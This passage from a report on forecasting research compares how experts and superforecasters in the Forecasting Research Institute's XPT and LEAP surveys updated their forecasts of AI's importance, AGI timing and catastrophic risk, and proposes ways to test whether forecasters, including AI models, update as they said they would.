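In an earlier second round, FRI sent XPT participants a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. OpenAI happened to release ChatGPT during that period, on 30 November. One question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, appeared in both the tournament and the survey. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 2.75% to 3%. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but the first figure comes from ten people and the second from 58, so the fall may only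 reflect who answered. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and some people replied before ChatGPT was released.

LEAP was built for repeat measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project, and LEAP first repeated a question in spring 2026. The question was how important AI will be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

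Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave twice, about nine months apart. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without an organised debate. Reassuringly, the superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most, also moved most.

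Individual answers moved in both directions, with about 15% of participants going up by more than a full level and 11% going down by more than one. It is hard to see what news in those nine months could have made AI look so much less important, so some of these changes are probably noise in how people answer an unfamiliar question. The small average rise is therefore more reliable than any one person's change.

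The same survey suggests that superforecasters as a group no longer expect advanced AI later than experts do. In the XPT, their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, against the experts' 2046. In LEAP, assuming that AGI arrives this century, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. The definitions and the people differ between the two, so the comparison can't show how any individual updated, but the reversal would be surprising if superforecasters had learned nothing from the misses of the past few years.

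LEAP's scale, however, measures AI's importance, not its danger. AI could reach level 9 by curing most diseases, and about 70% of superforecasters in the same survey expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. A forecaster could therefore raise their prediction by a whole level while becoming less worried about extinction.

The panel first reported forecasts of catastrophe in its next survey, in May and June 2026, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

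For 2050, the experts' forecasts were 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives their overall forecast for that year as 2%. An expert with these views should therefore move from 2% to about 5% if progress turns out to be rapid, and to 1% if it turns out to be slow. Forecasters have misjudged the speed of AI progress since 2022, and researchers could check whether experts update as their forecasts imply by asking the same people again. But a three-year panel that began in 2025 will end around 2028, before anyone can say whether progress was slow or rapid, so FRI would need to extend it or ask about progress so far.

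None of these surveys has measured whether people changed their estimates of existential risk by the amount they had said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggested a follow-up, but it could not begin until 2030. A researcher could get an answer sooner by choosing an indicator that resolves within a year, recording each person's P(U), P(U|yes) and P(U|no), and asking for P(U) again shortly before and shortly after the indicator resolves. Asking shortly before would help separate the effect of the resolution from the effect of months of other news.

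AI forecasters would be easier to test, since researchers can ask a model the same question as often as they like. In September 2026, FRI launched a dashboard that tracks how leading models' forecasts of catastrophe change over time. Its staff told Alexander that they are testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what would have happened. In FRI's tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.
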